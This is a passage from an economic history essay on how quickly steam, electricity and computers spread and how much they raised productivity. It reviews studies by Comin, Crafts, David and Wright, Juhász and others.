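The difference between electricity and computers is smaller among households. Counting from 1894 and 1971, Jovanovic and Rousseau found that American homes took up electric service and personal computers at about the same pace. Electric service reached half of homes around 1925, after 31 years, and census surveys found a computer in about half of homes in 2000, after 29. They found the similar pace puzzling because computing power had become cheaper much faster than electricity ever did. One possible reason is that buyers gain by waiting when a price is falling rapidly. Buyers also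 had to learn to use a computer, while the main obstacle to electric service was the cost of wiring, especially in the countryside. In both cases, households had to wait for products worth buying. Affordable personal computers arrived in the 1980s, and electrical appliances began to spread only after 1915.

The year 1929 may also be a poor end date for the electrical era. The spread of household electric service stalled then but resumed a few years later, so the Depression probably contributed to the pause. In factories, the share of electric drive rose by another eight percentage points in the 1930s.

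### When a country adopts and how much it uses

The American figures come from one of the first countries to adopt both technologies. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, but that this lag varied widely across countries and technologies and was shorter for newer ones.

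Comin and Hobijn inferred these lags from the shape of each country's adoption curve, because records of first use are patchy. In their model, use grows quickly just after a technology arrives and more slowly later. If two countries have the same income but telephone use is rising much faster in one, the model implies that telephones reached that country later. The method puts many countries on a common scale, but its accuracy depends on the assumption that the curves have the same underlying shape. The average lag was 47 years in Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft and 41 years, across 31 technologies, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a later study for the World Intellectual Property Organization. The later study added recent computing and clean-energy technologies, which could account for the shorter average.

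The finding that newer technologies spread faster may exaggerate the speed-up, because data that end in the 2000s cannot include a sixty-year lag for a technology invented in 1990. If countries that have yet to adopt the technology are missing from the data, the average lag covers only the quick adopters. This seems unlikely to explain all of the speed-up, since mobile phones reached most poor countries within a couple of decades, while railways took far longer.

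A country can have a technology and hardly use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) therefore separates the adoption lag from the intensity of use. On a graph of telephone calls relative to national income, the curves for several countries look much like one curve shifted sideways for some countries and down for others. A sideways shift means that the telephone arrived later, and a downward shift means that people use it less even long after it arrived. A country that gets telephones twenty years after another will eventually match its use, but if it also uses them half as intensively, a gap will remain.

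*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* covers 25 major technologies in 139 countries. Adoption lags in poor and rich countries converged over the past two centuries, but the intensity of use diverged. Differences in lags explain a significant part of the growing income gap in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity explain the gap in the twentieth. In the working-paper version, Comin and Mestieri attributed 80 percent of the divergence in income since 1820 to the changes in lags and intensity. This estimate comes from a growth model and depends on its assumptions about how technology raises income. Low income may also cause some of the low intensity of use in poor countries.

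*How Do New Technologies Diffuse* found that developing economies used technologies about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones. Arrival dates alone do not capture this difference. According to *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption*, measures that include intensity do not follow a logistic curve. That S-shaped curve mostly describes counts of who has a technology, and the volume of use can keep rising long after everyone has it.

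### How recent technologies spread across places and jobs

Technologies also spread slowly within a single rich country when researchers measure jobs instead of equipment. Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, tracked recent technologies through American job advertisements. They searched US patents with application dates from 1976 to 2014 for phrases that had not existed before 1970, and kept the phrases that mostly appeared in Wikipedia articles about technologies. This left 1,286 technologies, such as cloud computing and the smartphone. They found 51 million job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned at least one of them. They dated the start of each technology to the year when its mentions in patents first accelerated sharply.

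Kalyani and colleagues used transcripts of calls between company executives and investors to identify the technologies that mattered most to business. Of these, 56 percent came from Silicon Valley or the urban corridor between Boston and Washington. Jobs involving these technologies then spread slowly to other places. Their geographic concentration, measured across 917 urban areas, fell by 18.5 percent in a technology's first decade, which implies that the jobs take more than 50 years to disperse fully.

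Hiring shifted toward less educated workers over time. In a technology's first year, 57.1 percent of the advertised jobs required a college degree, at a time when about 30 percent of Americans had one. The figure fell by 0.23 percentage points a year, to about 50 percent after three decades. Low-skill jobs, which mostly involved using the technology, spread across the country much faster than high-skill ones. Research, development and production stayed near the places that had pioneered the technology, and those places kept a disproportionate share of the skilled jobs for about four decades.

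The 50-year figure is an extrapolation. The advertisements cover ten years, and even the oldest technologies in the study were little more than forty years old by the end of that period. If concentration fell by 18.5 percent of its original level each decade, it would reach zero after about 54 years. If it fell by 18.5 percent of the remaining level each decade, more than a third would be left after 50 years. The first decade's decline is therefore more reliable than the date of full dispersion.

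Kalyani and colleagues point out that job advertisements describe open positions, which employers may fill differently or not at all, and do not count jobs the technology destroyed. The study left out older technologies because employers stop mentioning a technology once it becomes ordinary. For example, they no longer advertise for staff who can work with electricity. Firms can also use a technology heavily without hiring anyone for it, so these results probably understate how quickly ordinary users took up the smartphone.

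### The dispute over quick energy transitions

In *How Long Will It Take?* (2016), the energy policy scholar Benjamin Sovacool used ten fast cases to challenge the prevailing view that changes between energy sources take many decades. Historians of coal, oil and electricity had done much to establish that view. Sovacool measured most of his cases by the years a technology took to go from 1 to 25 percent of its market. Indonesian households took about three years to switch to bottled-gas stoves, and Brazilian buyers of new cars took one year to switch to models that run on either petrol or ethanol. Nuclear power in France took 11 years, and air conditioning in American homes took 16. He also argued that past transitions were largely unplanned, and that governments could make future ones quicker.

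Arnulf Grubler, Charlie Wilson and Gregory Nemet replied in the same year with *Apples, Oranges, and Consistent Comparisons of the Temporal Dynamics of Energy Transitions*. Their main objection was that the ten cases differ in what is spreading, how large the market is and when the measurement starts. A consistent comparison would use the same stretch of the adoption curve for each case, such as 10 to 90 percent, and include the formative years in which engineers make a technology work and firms learn to build it. They accepted that change can be quick under some conditions. A country that imports a mature technology can move faster than the pioneers, as British factories did with electric power.

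The objection is persuasive for several of the cases. French utilities built most of their reactors after two decades of nuclear work in France and the United States, to a design that a French manufacturer had licensed from Westinghouse. Brazil had run an ethanol programme since the 1970s, so filling stations already sold the fuel. The Brazilian figure also counts only new cars. If drivers replace a fifteenth of all cars each year and every buyer switches, the new type still takes nearly four years to reach a quarter of the cars in use and fifteen to reach all of them.

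Still, Sovacool's cases are real, and a government that wants to cut coal use may care little whether another country did the early engineering. The two sides mostly disagree about which question the evidence should answer. Sovacool's figures may be the better guide for a technology already on sale elsewhere, but the full history, including the formative years, is the better guide for one that no country has yet made practical.

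Whether American factory electrification counts as slow or quick depends on the measure. Devine's figures imply that electric motors reached 1 percent of factory drive in about 1893 and 25 percent in 1909. David and Wright called the change "long-delayed", but by Sovacool's measure, the time taken to go from 1 to 25 percent, it took about 16 years. Air conditioning took the same time, and he counted it as quick.

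### Six answers for one technology

The next table shows how long electricity took to spread in the United States, depending on the starting point, market and measure used. Most of the dates are interpolated between surveys.

| Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of factory drive, about 1893 | 25 percent of factory drive, 1909 | about 16 |
| A tenth of the ceiling in factories, about 1902 | Nine-tenths of the ceiling, 1929 | about 27 |
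| First factory motor, probably 1883 | Half of factory drive, 1919 | about 36 |
| Pearl Street station, 1882 | Half of homes, about 1925 | about 43 |
| Pearl Street station, 1882 | Half of factory power from purchased current, about 1928 | about 46 |
| Pearl Street station, 1882 | Half of farms, about 1946 | about 64 |

Electricity reached half of farms about twenty years after it reached half of homes, although the same kinds of power station supplied both. Utilities wired city homes first because each mile of line reached many customers, and most farms had to wait for the federal lending programme of the 1930s. A national average can therefore look like one smooth S-curve even though it combines fast adoption in towns with slow adoption in the countryside.

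The row for purchased current uses the census figures that Atack and Bateman compiled in *Power in manufacturing*. Their total for factory power capacity includes engines, waterwheels and motors that ran on utility power. Purchased current supplied 9 percent of this capacity in 1909, 32 percent in 1919 and 53 percent in 1929. This measure is the right one for studying the growth of utilities and power grids. It shows electricity reaching a majority nearly a decade later than Devine's measure does, because many factories had motors long before they stopped generating their own current.

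Horsepower shares also depend on how factories arranged their motors. A factory with 100 horsepower of motors in group drive and 100 horsepower of steam engines turning shafts has an electric share of 50 percent. If the owner switches the electric half to unit drive, giving each machine its own motor, the motors may need 500 horsepower to do the same work. The electric share then rises to 83 percent, although no additional machines run on electricity. This effect must explain some of the rise in the 1920s, when unit drive became common. The share of factory work that ran on electricity probably grew more slowly in that decade than the electric share of horsepower.

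## Growth estimates for steam and the Industrial Revolution

Adoption figures measure how far a technology has spread, but not how much it adds to an economy's output. Historians have argued longest about steam's contribution, and part of the argument has been over the word "revolution". French writers of the early nineteenth century compared the changes in industry with their own political revolution. The English historian Arnold Toynbee made "Industrial Revolution" a standard term through lectures published in 1884, the year after his death. John Clapham objected in 1926 that no British industry had gone through a complete technical revolution before 1830. T. S. Ashton used the term in the title of his short history of the period in 1948, but warned that economic change is seldom as sudden as the word implies.

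### Rostow's take-off and the lower growth rates

The American economist Walt Rostow gave the most definite account of a sudden break. In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), he argued that industrial countries go through a "take-off" lasting two or three decades, during which investment rises from 5 percent of national income or less to over 10 percent, and one or two leading industries drive growth in the rest of the economy. He dated Britain's take-off to 1783–1802 and named cotton textiles as the leading industry.

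In *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959* (1962), Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output grew about three times as fast after 1780 as before, which seemed to fit a sudden transition. The economic historians C. Knick Harley and Nicholas Crafts later cut these growth figures heavily, Harley in a 1982 index of industrial output and Crafts in a 1985 book covering the whole economy. The table gives growth in percent a year.

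| Period | Output, Deane and Cole | Output, Crafts | Output per head, Deane and Cole | Output per head, Crafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–80 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1780–1801 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 1801–31 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

Much of the revision concerned the weight of cotton. An index of industrial output averages the growth of many industries, weighted by size. Crafts estimated that cotton made up under 3 percent of British industry in 1770 and about 17 percent in 1801. If cotton grew by 8 percent a year and everything else by 1 percent, industry as a whole would grow by about 1.2 percent a year with a cotton weight of 3 percent, and by about 2.2 percent with a weight of 17 percent. An index that gives cotton too much weight in the early years will therefore show an early surge.

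Investment also rose more slowly than Rostow had supposed. Crafts estimated it at about 6 percent of national income in 1760, 8 percent in 1801 and 12 percent in 1831, so the share took some seventy years to double instead of twenty.

Estimates of total factor productivity changed in the same direction. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2004) compares his figures with Charles Feinstein's from 1981. Feinstein estimated that productivity grew 0.2 percent a year before 1800, 1.3 percent from 1800 to 1830 and 0.8 percent in the middle of the century. Crafts estimates no growth in 1760–80, 0.3 percent a year in 1780–1831 and 0.75 percent in 1831–73. His figures do not show Feinstein's surge, and growth is fastest after the period that most people call the Industrial Revolution.

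### Were national averages the right evidence?

Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson defended the older view in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1992), arguing that national growth rates could not settle whether a revolution had happened. The new indexes rested on a limited set of industries, and historians had estimated the size of many other trades from men's occupations, although women and children did much of the work. Berg and Hudson also rejected the division of the economy into a modern sector and a stagnant traditional one, because workshops that relied on hand tools also changed their products and how they divided the work. Change was also concentrated in a few regions, and national averages conceal that Lancashire and the West Riding of Yorkshire gained industry while some southern counties lost it.

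Crafts and Harley restated their estimates later the same year. They revised some of the industrial figures, but growth remained far below Deane and Cole's rates. They also pointed out that slow growth in output per head was compatible with a great change in how people earned their living, since Britain had moved workers out of farming unusually early. Crafts and Harley seem to have the stronger case on growth rates. The missing trades may have grown faster than they assumed, but Deane and Cole's rates would probably hold only if small workshops had grown almost as fast as the mechanized industries. Berg and Hudson are right that a national average is poor evidence of how abrupt the change was for people in Manchester.

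Peter Temin's *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* (1997) used foreign trade, rather than the national accounts, to test a narrow view, in which technical progress was mostly confined to a few industries such as cotton and iron, against a broad view, in which many industries improved. Temin reasoned that if only a few industries had improved, their exports would have pushed up British wages. Nails, for example, would have become more expensive because nail makers' wages rose while their output did not, and Britain would have ended up importing them. But Britain went on exporting hardware, leather goods, glass and many other manufactures in the first half of the nineteenth century, so Temin concluded that these industries must have been improving too.

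Harley and Crafts answered in 2000 with a simulation of the British economy and its trade. In their model, a growing population on a fixed amount of land needed more and more imported food, which Britain had to pay for with exports. Foreigners would buy only so much extra cotton cloth as its price fell, so Britain also exported other manufactures, and it could export hardware even if hardware makers had not become more productive. Temin disputed the model's assumptions, particularly about farming and how readily buyers switched between British and foreign goods. The simulation shows that the trade record does not prove the broad view, but it cannot establish the narrow view, because its results depend on quantities that nobody measured at the time.

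### How growth accounting treats a new technology

A technology can also spread very fast and still barely affect national figures. Growth accounting, the method of subtraction that yields total factor productivity, makes the reason plain. To study a single technology, economists treat its equipment as a separate kind of capital:

growth of output per worker = (technology's share of income × growth of its capital per worker) + (other capital's share of income × growth of other capital per worker) + total factor productivity growth

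Suppose the owners of a new kind of machine earn 1 percent of national income from it, and the stock of machines per worker grows by 15 percent a year. The machines then add 0.01 × 15, or 0.15 percentage points, to annual growth. Few people would notice this, since it is smaller than the usual errors in national statistics. If the owners earn 5 percent of national income and the stock grows at the same rate, the machines add 0.75 points, a large part of growth in most economies. The technology is spreading no faster in the second case, and its users may be no better at using it.

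The contribution therefore starts small even if every user benefits immediately. In an economy growing by 2 percent a year, income from the machines would take about thirteen years to rise from 1 to 5 percent of the total if each machine kept earning the same amount, and longer if earnings per machine fell as machines became common. Arithmetic alone thus explains some of the delay between an invention and a productivity surge, without old buildings or slow learning.

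The method assumes that a machine's earnings measure what it adds to output, so any benefit that other firms get without paying for it appears in the remainder. It also does not show how much slower growth would have been without the technology, since owners would have invested in something else.

### Steam's contribution by period

Crafts applied this method to steam in Britain. He added up the contributions of stationary engines, railways and steamships, counting both the growth of the equipment and the productivity gains in supplying steam power and transport. The table shows his estimates in percentage points of annual growth in output per worker.

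| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | negligible | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The power of stationary steam engines per worker grew by 4.3 percent a year in 1760–1800 and by 3.9 percent a year in 1870–1910. But income from engines was only about 0.1 percent of national income in the earlier period, against 2.2 percent in the later one. Growth in engine power therefore added about 0.004 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker in the earlier period and 0.09 in the later one.

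Crafts measured productivity gains in steam power itself by its falling cost. In 1900 prices, a horsepower cost a user £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. Britain had about 9.7 million steam horsepower by 1910, so the saving of £3.90 per horsepower came to nearly £38 million a year, or 1.8 percent of national output. Spread over forty years, this is about 0.05 percentage points a year.

Crafts concluded that steam had its greatest effect in the second half of the nineteenth century, about eighty years after Watt's engine, and that it never dominated British growth. Even in its best period, steam contributed less than the 0.68 percentage points a year that he reports for information technology in the United States in 1974–90. His growth accounts imply that output per worker rose by a little over 1 percent a year between 1831 and 1873, so steam may still have supplied about a third of the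 growth at its peak.

How long steam took to make its largest contribution to growth depends on the starting date, as it does for electricity. Britain's first major railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and railways made their largest contribution within forty years. Steam took about 140 years to reach its peak contribution if we count from Newcomen's engine of 1712.

Some economists would attribute less growth to steam than Crafts did. Robert Fogel, who studied American railroads in the 1960s, argued that money invested in a new technology would have earned a normal return elsewhere, so only the productivity gains should be credited to the technology. Counting only those gains reduces steam's contribution to about 0.04 percentage points in 1830–50, 0.21 in 1850–70 and 0.16 in 1870–1910. This is roughly half of Crafts's estimate, but the timing hardly changes. Including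 benefits that other firms received without paying could raise the figures, but Crafts thinks that most of these also came after 1850, because the main textile inventions of the eighteenth century were originally designed for other sources of power.

### Why steam came late

Factories had few steam engines for a long time. In *The Early Diffusion of the Steam Engine in Britain, 1700–1800* (2011), Alessandro Nuvolari, Bart Verspagen and Nick von Tunzelmann extended an older list of the engines that British builders had put up in the eighteenth century. The extended list had about 2,200 engines, only around a fifth of them built by Boulton and Watt. Newcomen engines were still common where coal was cheap, because saving fuel was worth little there. Britain's total steam power in 1800 was 35,000 horsepower, or about 16 per engine on the list and a little more per engine still working.

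Water supplied 120,000 horsepower in the same year, according to the historian John Kanefsky's estimates, which Crafts uses. Steam did not match water until 1830, when each supplied 165,000 horsepower. By 1870 steam supplied over 2 million horsepower and water 230,000, but mining and cotton textiles still used almost half of the steam power. Farming and most services used hardly any.

Crafts attributes the delay to cost. A Newcomen engine burned about 30 pounds of coal for each horsepower-hour, Watt's engine 12.5, and the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century 5. Cornish tin mines used high pressure early in the century because their coal was expensive. Lancashire mill owners had cheap coal and needed reliable power, so high pressure did not pay for them until the Lancashire boiler appeared in the early 1840s. At sea, the weight of the coal mattered even more, since every ton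 displaced cargo. Steamships were economical on voyages of up to about 3,500 miles in 1870 and on routes to the Far East by the 1890s.

In *Understanding successive industrial revolutions*, Nuvolari argues that many engineers resisted the idea of working with high-pressure steam, and that this resistance delayed its use in manufacturing more than technical difficulties did. He treats low-pressure and high-pressure steam as separate bodies of knowledge, although the engines looked much alike. Mines, mills and ships also adopted high pressure at different times, after engineers in each field had developed their own methods. Steam power took more than a century to develop, and many other inventions arrived in the meantime, so it is hard to link steam to any single surge in growth.

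Crafts estimates that the growing use of steam engines added 0.18 percentage points to annual growth in output per industrial worker in 1830–70 and 0.39 points in 1870–1910. These figures also weigh against the idea that growth slowed in late Victorian Britain because steam's contribution had faded.

If steam contributed so little to growth before 1830, other changes must account for most of the earlier growth. Crafts argued in *Productivity growth in the Industrial Revolution* (2002) that technological change as a whole explained all of the acceleration in output per worker and let a fast-growing population avoid a fall in living standards.

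### When productivity began to grow

The lower growth rates also imply that Britain was already richer in the middle of the eighteenth century than people had thought, so some growth must have come earlier. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, looked for its beginning in records of wages and population from 1250 to 1870. Their simplest model treats England as an economy of workers on a fixed amount of land:

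log real wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

α measures how far wages fall when more people work the same land. Its estimated value, 0.70, is based on the Black Death, which killed a large part of the population in 1348–49 and so made labor scarce. At that value, a 10 percent rise in population should cut wages by about 7 percent if productivity is unchanged. If wages fall by only 3 percent, productivity must have risen by about 4 percent.

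England's population and real wages were almost the same in the 1630s as in about 1300, which implies that productivity had not grown in between. Wages and population then began to rise together. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated that the most likely date of this change was 1600. The table gives their estimates of productivity growth per decade under three versions of the model.

| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1810 | After 1810 |
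|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labor only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Land also becomes less important after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Only the first two versions show something like a revolution after 1810, because the third treats land differently. England's population rose very quickly after 1760. If land had remained as important as before, this should have pushed wages down sharply, so only a great rise in productivity could explain why wages went up. Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the third version, in which coal replaces sources of energy that need land. They used records of land rents to estimate that the effect of land on output roughly halved by 1860. They class this as a change in the structure of production rather than productivity growth, though it still made England richer.

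The preferred estimate of 5 percent a decade, or about 0.5 percent a year, lies between Crafts's figures of 0.3 percent for 1780–1831 and 0.75 percent for 1831–73, although he used quite different data. The agreement is good evidence for slow productivity growth. The role of steam is less certain. Bouscasse and colleagues link the declining importance of land to the steam engine, but steam supplied no more power than water until 1830. Any decline before then probably owed more to burning coal for heat and to workers leaving farming.

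It is also uncertain whether growth rose in steps. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated the date of the first break from the data but assumed the second, in 1810. Their model lets the average growth rate change only at these two dates, so it would show even a steady acceleration as steps. In the simplest version, growth averaged 3.2 percent a decade in 1600–40, 4.2 percent in 1640–80 and 4.5 percent in 1680–1810, which looks more like a gradual rise. The method also assumes that employers paid workers what they added to output. If people worked more days each year, as some historians think, the preferred estimates rise to 3 percent a decade before 1810 and 6 percent after.

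### French cotton mills

Cotton spinning is the best candidate for a sudden change within the Industrial Revolution. By one estimate the first spinning jennies tripled a spinner's output, and the real price of the finest yarn fell by 93 percent between 1785 and 1800. National estimates cannot show what happened inside the mills, but *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) studies French mills using government surveys of 340 mechanized mills in 1806 and 528 in the 1840s.

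Spinners had worked at home, so mill owners had to invent the factory as well as buy the machines. Machines at every stage had to run together and feed one another, power had to reach every floor, and the walls had to withstand the vibration. Spinners needed daylight, and cotton dust burned easily. Owners also had to find a new way to pay workers. At home, spinners were paid by the piece, but in a mill the whole line set the pace, and nobody could tell how much one person had contributed. British mills took until about 1830 to settle on a workable wage system. French owners could learn only so much from Britain, which restricted machinery exports and had no manuals of good practice until the 1830s.

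Mistakes in one part of a mill also reduced the value of everything else. Suppose a mill has four tasks, and its output is its full potential multiplied by its efficiency at each one. A mill that is 90 percent efficient at all four reaches 66 percent of its potential. If a bad layout cuts one task to 30 percent, the mill reaches only 22 percent, even though the other three tasks are still at 90 percent.

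In 1806 a cotton mill at the 90th percentile produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th percentile. By 1840 the ratio had fallen to 3.2, as output per worker rose by 3.9 percent a year at the 10th percentile and by 1.0 percent at the 90th. Average output per worker rose by 82 percent, mostly because the worst mills disappeared. In metalworking and paper making, where factories were centuries old, new techniques also raised output per worker, but good and bad plants improved by similar amounts. This comparison is the strongest reason to think that the need to reorganize production caused the pattern in cotton.

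Few of the early mills lasted long enough to benefit. Only 5 percent of those in the 1806 survey survived to 1840, against 38 percent of metalworking plants. Newer mills were 58 percent more productive than older ones in 1806, and the advantage remained when Juhász and colleagues controlled for the type of machine. If learning to run the machines had been the main difficulty, the older mills should have been more productive. By 1840 newer mills had no advantage, presumably because good layouts had become common knowledge.

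Floor plans of 59 mills support this explanation. Mills from before 1820 had up to seven storeys and ranged from long and narrow to square. Most later mills had about three storeys and were roughly twice as long as wide, close to the design most likely to survive. Knowledge seems to have spread locally, because mills near a highly productive mill were more productive themselves in 1806. This effect had largely disappeared by 1840.

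The floor plans probably overrepresent large and successful mills, so the early variety may have been even greater. Napoleon's wartime blockade of British trade is a possible alternative explanation, because it protected some French regions more than others, and protected mills may have failed when peace came. When Juhász and colleagues compared mills within the same region, the gap between the top and bottom of the industry narrowed somewhat, but productivity still grew almost twice as fast at the bottom as at the top.

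## Productivity statistics for electrification and computing

Output per worker in the French cotton industry kept rising for a generation after the first mill owners bought their machines. In the late 1980s economists wondered whether computers were following a similar course, because American firms had bought many of them while productivity growth fell to its lowest rate in decades. In July 1987 Robert Solow, who won the Nobel prize in economics later that year, wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists soon called this puzzle the productivity paradox.

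In 2000, David reported estimates he had made with Moses Abramovitz that total factor productivity in the American private economy grew by 1.45 percent a year in 1929–66 but by only 0.04 percent a year in 1966–89. Growth on this measure had also been slow from the 1830s to the 1880s, when most of the rise in output per hour came from giving each worker more equipment. The slow growth of the 1980s, however, followed decades of fast growth and coincided with a wave of celebrated inventions.

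### Electricity in 1900 and computers in 1990

David answered in 1990 that electricity had also spread without an immediate rise in productivity growth. He matched the dates of the lamp and the first power stations with those of the memory chip and the microprocessor, so that 1990 corresponded to 1900. He wrote that an observer in 1900 might well have seen dynamos everywhere but in the productivity statistics. Industrial productivity growth in Britain and the United States slowed between 1890 and 1913, when electrical inventions were attracting the most attention.

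David then showed how little electricity had spread by the matching date. In 1899 about 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical drive in factories. Computers were at a roughly comparable stage, widely visible but still doing a small part of the work. David later cited estimates by Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh that computers supplied 4.9 percent of the services US businesses got from durable equipment in 1985 and 13.8 percent in 1990.

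David's last step was to show by algebra that a cost-saving method adds most to productivity growth only after its share of output has passed 50 percent. The gain in any year depends on how much production switches to the new method that year, and when adoption follows an S-shaped curve, switching is fastest near the middle. Suppose electric drive cuts a factory's costs by a fifth and its share follows the logistic curve that fits American factories, with the odds of use growing 16 percent a year. Switching then adds about 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth when the share is 5 percent, and about 0.8 points when it is a little over 50 percent.

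By the same calculation, diffusion raises productivity growth by less than one percentage point a year over three decades, whereas productivity growth in American manufacturing jumped by about five points after 1919. Diffusion can explain why the gains were small in 1900, but it cannot explain most of the jump.

### Whether the statistics missed the gains

Economists offered three main explanations for the paradox: the statistics understated output, enthusiasts had oversold computers, or the change took a long time. David favoured the third but thought all three were partly true.

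The argument that computers were oversold rested on the small size of the investment in them. Daniel Sichel estimated in 1997 that computer hardware earned about 0.9 percent of national output and software about 0.7 percent. Between 1987 and 1993 these stocks grew by about 17 and 15 percent a year, so together they added about 0.26 percentage points to annual growth. Like early steam engines, computers earned too small a share of income to raise national growth much. Their small share does not explain why growth from other sources collapsed.

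The argument that productivity growth was mismeasured starts with price indexes. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing the value of sales by a price index, so an index that overstates inflation understates output growth. In the 1990s a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin concluded that the US consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 points a year. David added 0.6 to 1.1 points to growth after 1966 and nothing to growth before. This raised productivity growth in 1966–89 to between 0.64 and 1.14 percent a year, still below the earlier rate of 1.45 percent. His test favored the mismeasurement argument, since the commission had given no reason to think that the error began in the 1960s.

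Zvi Griliches pointed to the growth of industries whose output is hard to measure, such as construction, trade and finance. Their share of private output averaged about 50 percent in 1947–69 and 60 percent in 1969–90. Measured output per hour grew about 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly in these industries than elsewhere, so the shift lowered the national growth rate by about 0.13 points, less than an eighth of the slowdown.

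David thought new products were a more promising explanation. Prices usually fall fastest while a product is new, but statisticians add it to the price index only after it has won a sizeable market, so they miss the steepest part of the fall. The error grows when products turn over faster. David roughly estimated that new items rose from 9 to 46 percent of the products in American supermarkets between 1975 and 1992. Jack Triplett, a specialist in price measurement, objected that the number of new supermarket products had grown faster in 1948–72 than in 1972–94. David replied that the turnover of products matters more than the growth in their number. He may be right, but supermarket data are limited evidence for a claim about the whole economy.

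Early productivity statistics for electricity must also have missed improvements in quality. Electric light was safer than gas, and passengers preferred electric trams to horse-drawn ones, but the national accounts recorded little of either benefit. Some of the lag before a productivity surge is therefore probably due to measurement error, since early users of a technology often get a better service before they get a cheaper one.

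### The American surge of the 1920s

David's comparison depends on the surge in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War, which few economists dispute. In the series David and Wright use for international comparison, total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by 0.2 percent a year in 1909–19, 5.3 percent in 1919–29 and slightly under 2 percent in 1929–37. In the 1920s, productivity grew much more slowly in most of the economy. John Kendrick estimated the gain over the decade at 76 percent in manufacturing, 41 percent in mining, 14 percent in farming and about 22 percent in the private economy overall.

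The decade before 1919 is a poor baseline because it included the war, and a low baseline makes later acceleration look larger. David and Wright therefore also used annual figures for output per hour, which let them end the earlier period in 1914. Trend growth rose from 1.5 percent a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1 percent in 1919–29. The acceleration on this measure, 3.6 percentage points, is smaller but still very large.

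A surge in average productivity growth can come from a few industries or from nearly all of them. Arnold Harberger, in his 1998 presidential address to the American Economic Association, compared the two patterns to mushrooms and yeast. Yeast makes a loaf rise evenly, as a cause common to all industries would raise productivity. Mushrooms pop up in unpredictable places, like gains that come from "1001 different causes" in particular industries and firms. In an economy with ten industries of equal size, average productivity growth would be 2 percent if productivity grew by 2 percent in every industry, or if it grew by 10 percent in two and not at all in the other eight. To distinguish such cases, Harberger ranked industries from the fastest-growing to the slowest and plotted their cumulative contributions. Yeast-like growth gives a nearly straight line, while mushroom-like growth gives a line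 that climbs steeply and then flattens or falls.

Harberger found that productivity growth in the 1970s and 1980s was concentrated in a few industries, a pattern he called "mushrooms". David and Wright found that growth in the 1920s was spread across industries, the pattern he called "yeast". Productivity grew faster in 1919–29 than in 1909–19 in 13 of 14 industry groups, and transportation equipment was the exception only because it had done so well in the 1910s. Capital per unit of output also fell in 15 of 17 groups during the 1920s, after rising in all 17 in 1899–1909 and in 12 of them in 1909–19. The fall was related to how far each industry had electrified its power, and the relation grew stronger over the decade. Unit drive would be expected to reduce capital per unit of output, since it let owners do without shafting and heavy buildings.

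### Dearer labor and the comparison with Britain

An even spread of gains can have more than one common cause, and David and Wright named two, electricity and a sharp rise in the price of labor. More than a million European immigrants a year arrived in the decade before 1914. The First World War cut off the flow, and laws passed in the early 1920s kept it low. By then industrial workers earned 50 to 70 percent more per hour, relative to the general price level, than they had ten years earlier. Fewer workers left their jobs, and employers became choosier about whom they hired.

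David and Wright found that output per worker tended to rise more in industries where output per unit of capital also rose more. If firms had merely used more machines and fewer workers, output per worker should have risen most where output per unit of capital rose least. David and Wright suggest that electrification also made labor more efficient. Materials reached workers faster and more reliably, a local power supply gave individuals more discretion over their tasks, and the risk of disrupting an electrified plant made steady, experienced employees more valuable.

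Expensive labor alone cannot have been enough to produce a surge in productivity like the American one. Relative to wholesale prices, manufacturing wages rose by 4.5 percent a year in Britain between 1913 and 1924 and by 4.4 percent in the United States. Yet total factor productivity growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6 percent a year in 1873–1913 to 1.9 percent in 1924–37. The British record resembles the American one in other ways. Capital per unit of output fell in every manufacturing group, and productivity grew faster after 1929, while the national grid was being built, than in the previous five years.

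David and Wright attribute the remaining difference partly to experience and schooling. American managers were used to paying high wages, and by the 1920s educational reforms had given them many more high school graduates to hire. Employers valued these recruits' ability to follow written instructions, switch between routines and work reliably more than what they had learned in class. Meanwhile, British apprenticeship was declining, and no new system of technical schooling had replaced it. The explanation is plausible, but Britain in the 1920s also had an overvalued currency and shrinking export markets, and a comparison of two countries cannot separate so many causes.

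### Japan, Germany and the date of the change

Japan is a useful third case because the end of European immigration had no bearing on its labor market. David and Wright cite estimates by the economic historian Ryoshin Minami that productivity in Japanese manufacturing grew by 2.2 percent a year in 1908–20, 4.3 percent in 1920–30 and 2.2 percent in 1930–38. Small electric motors let weaving sheds and match factories mechanize for the first time, since steam engines had been too expensive for small plants. But in an older set of estimates, by Kazushi Ohkawa and Henry Rosovsky, productivity grew more slowly in the 1920s than in the years before and after. David and Wright trust Minami's series more because he allowed for changes in working hours and equipment use.

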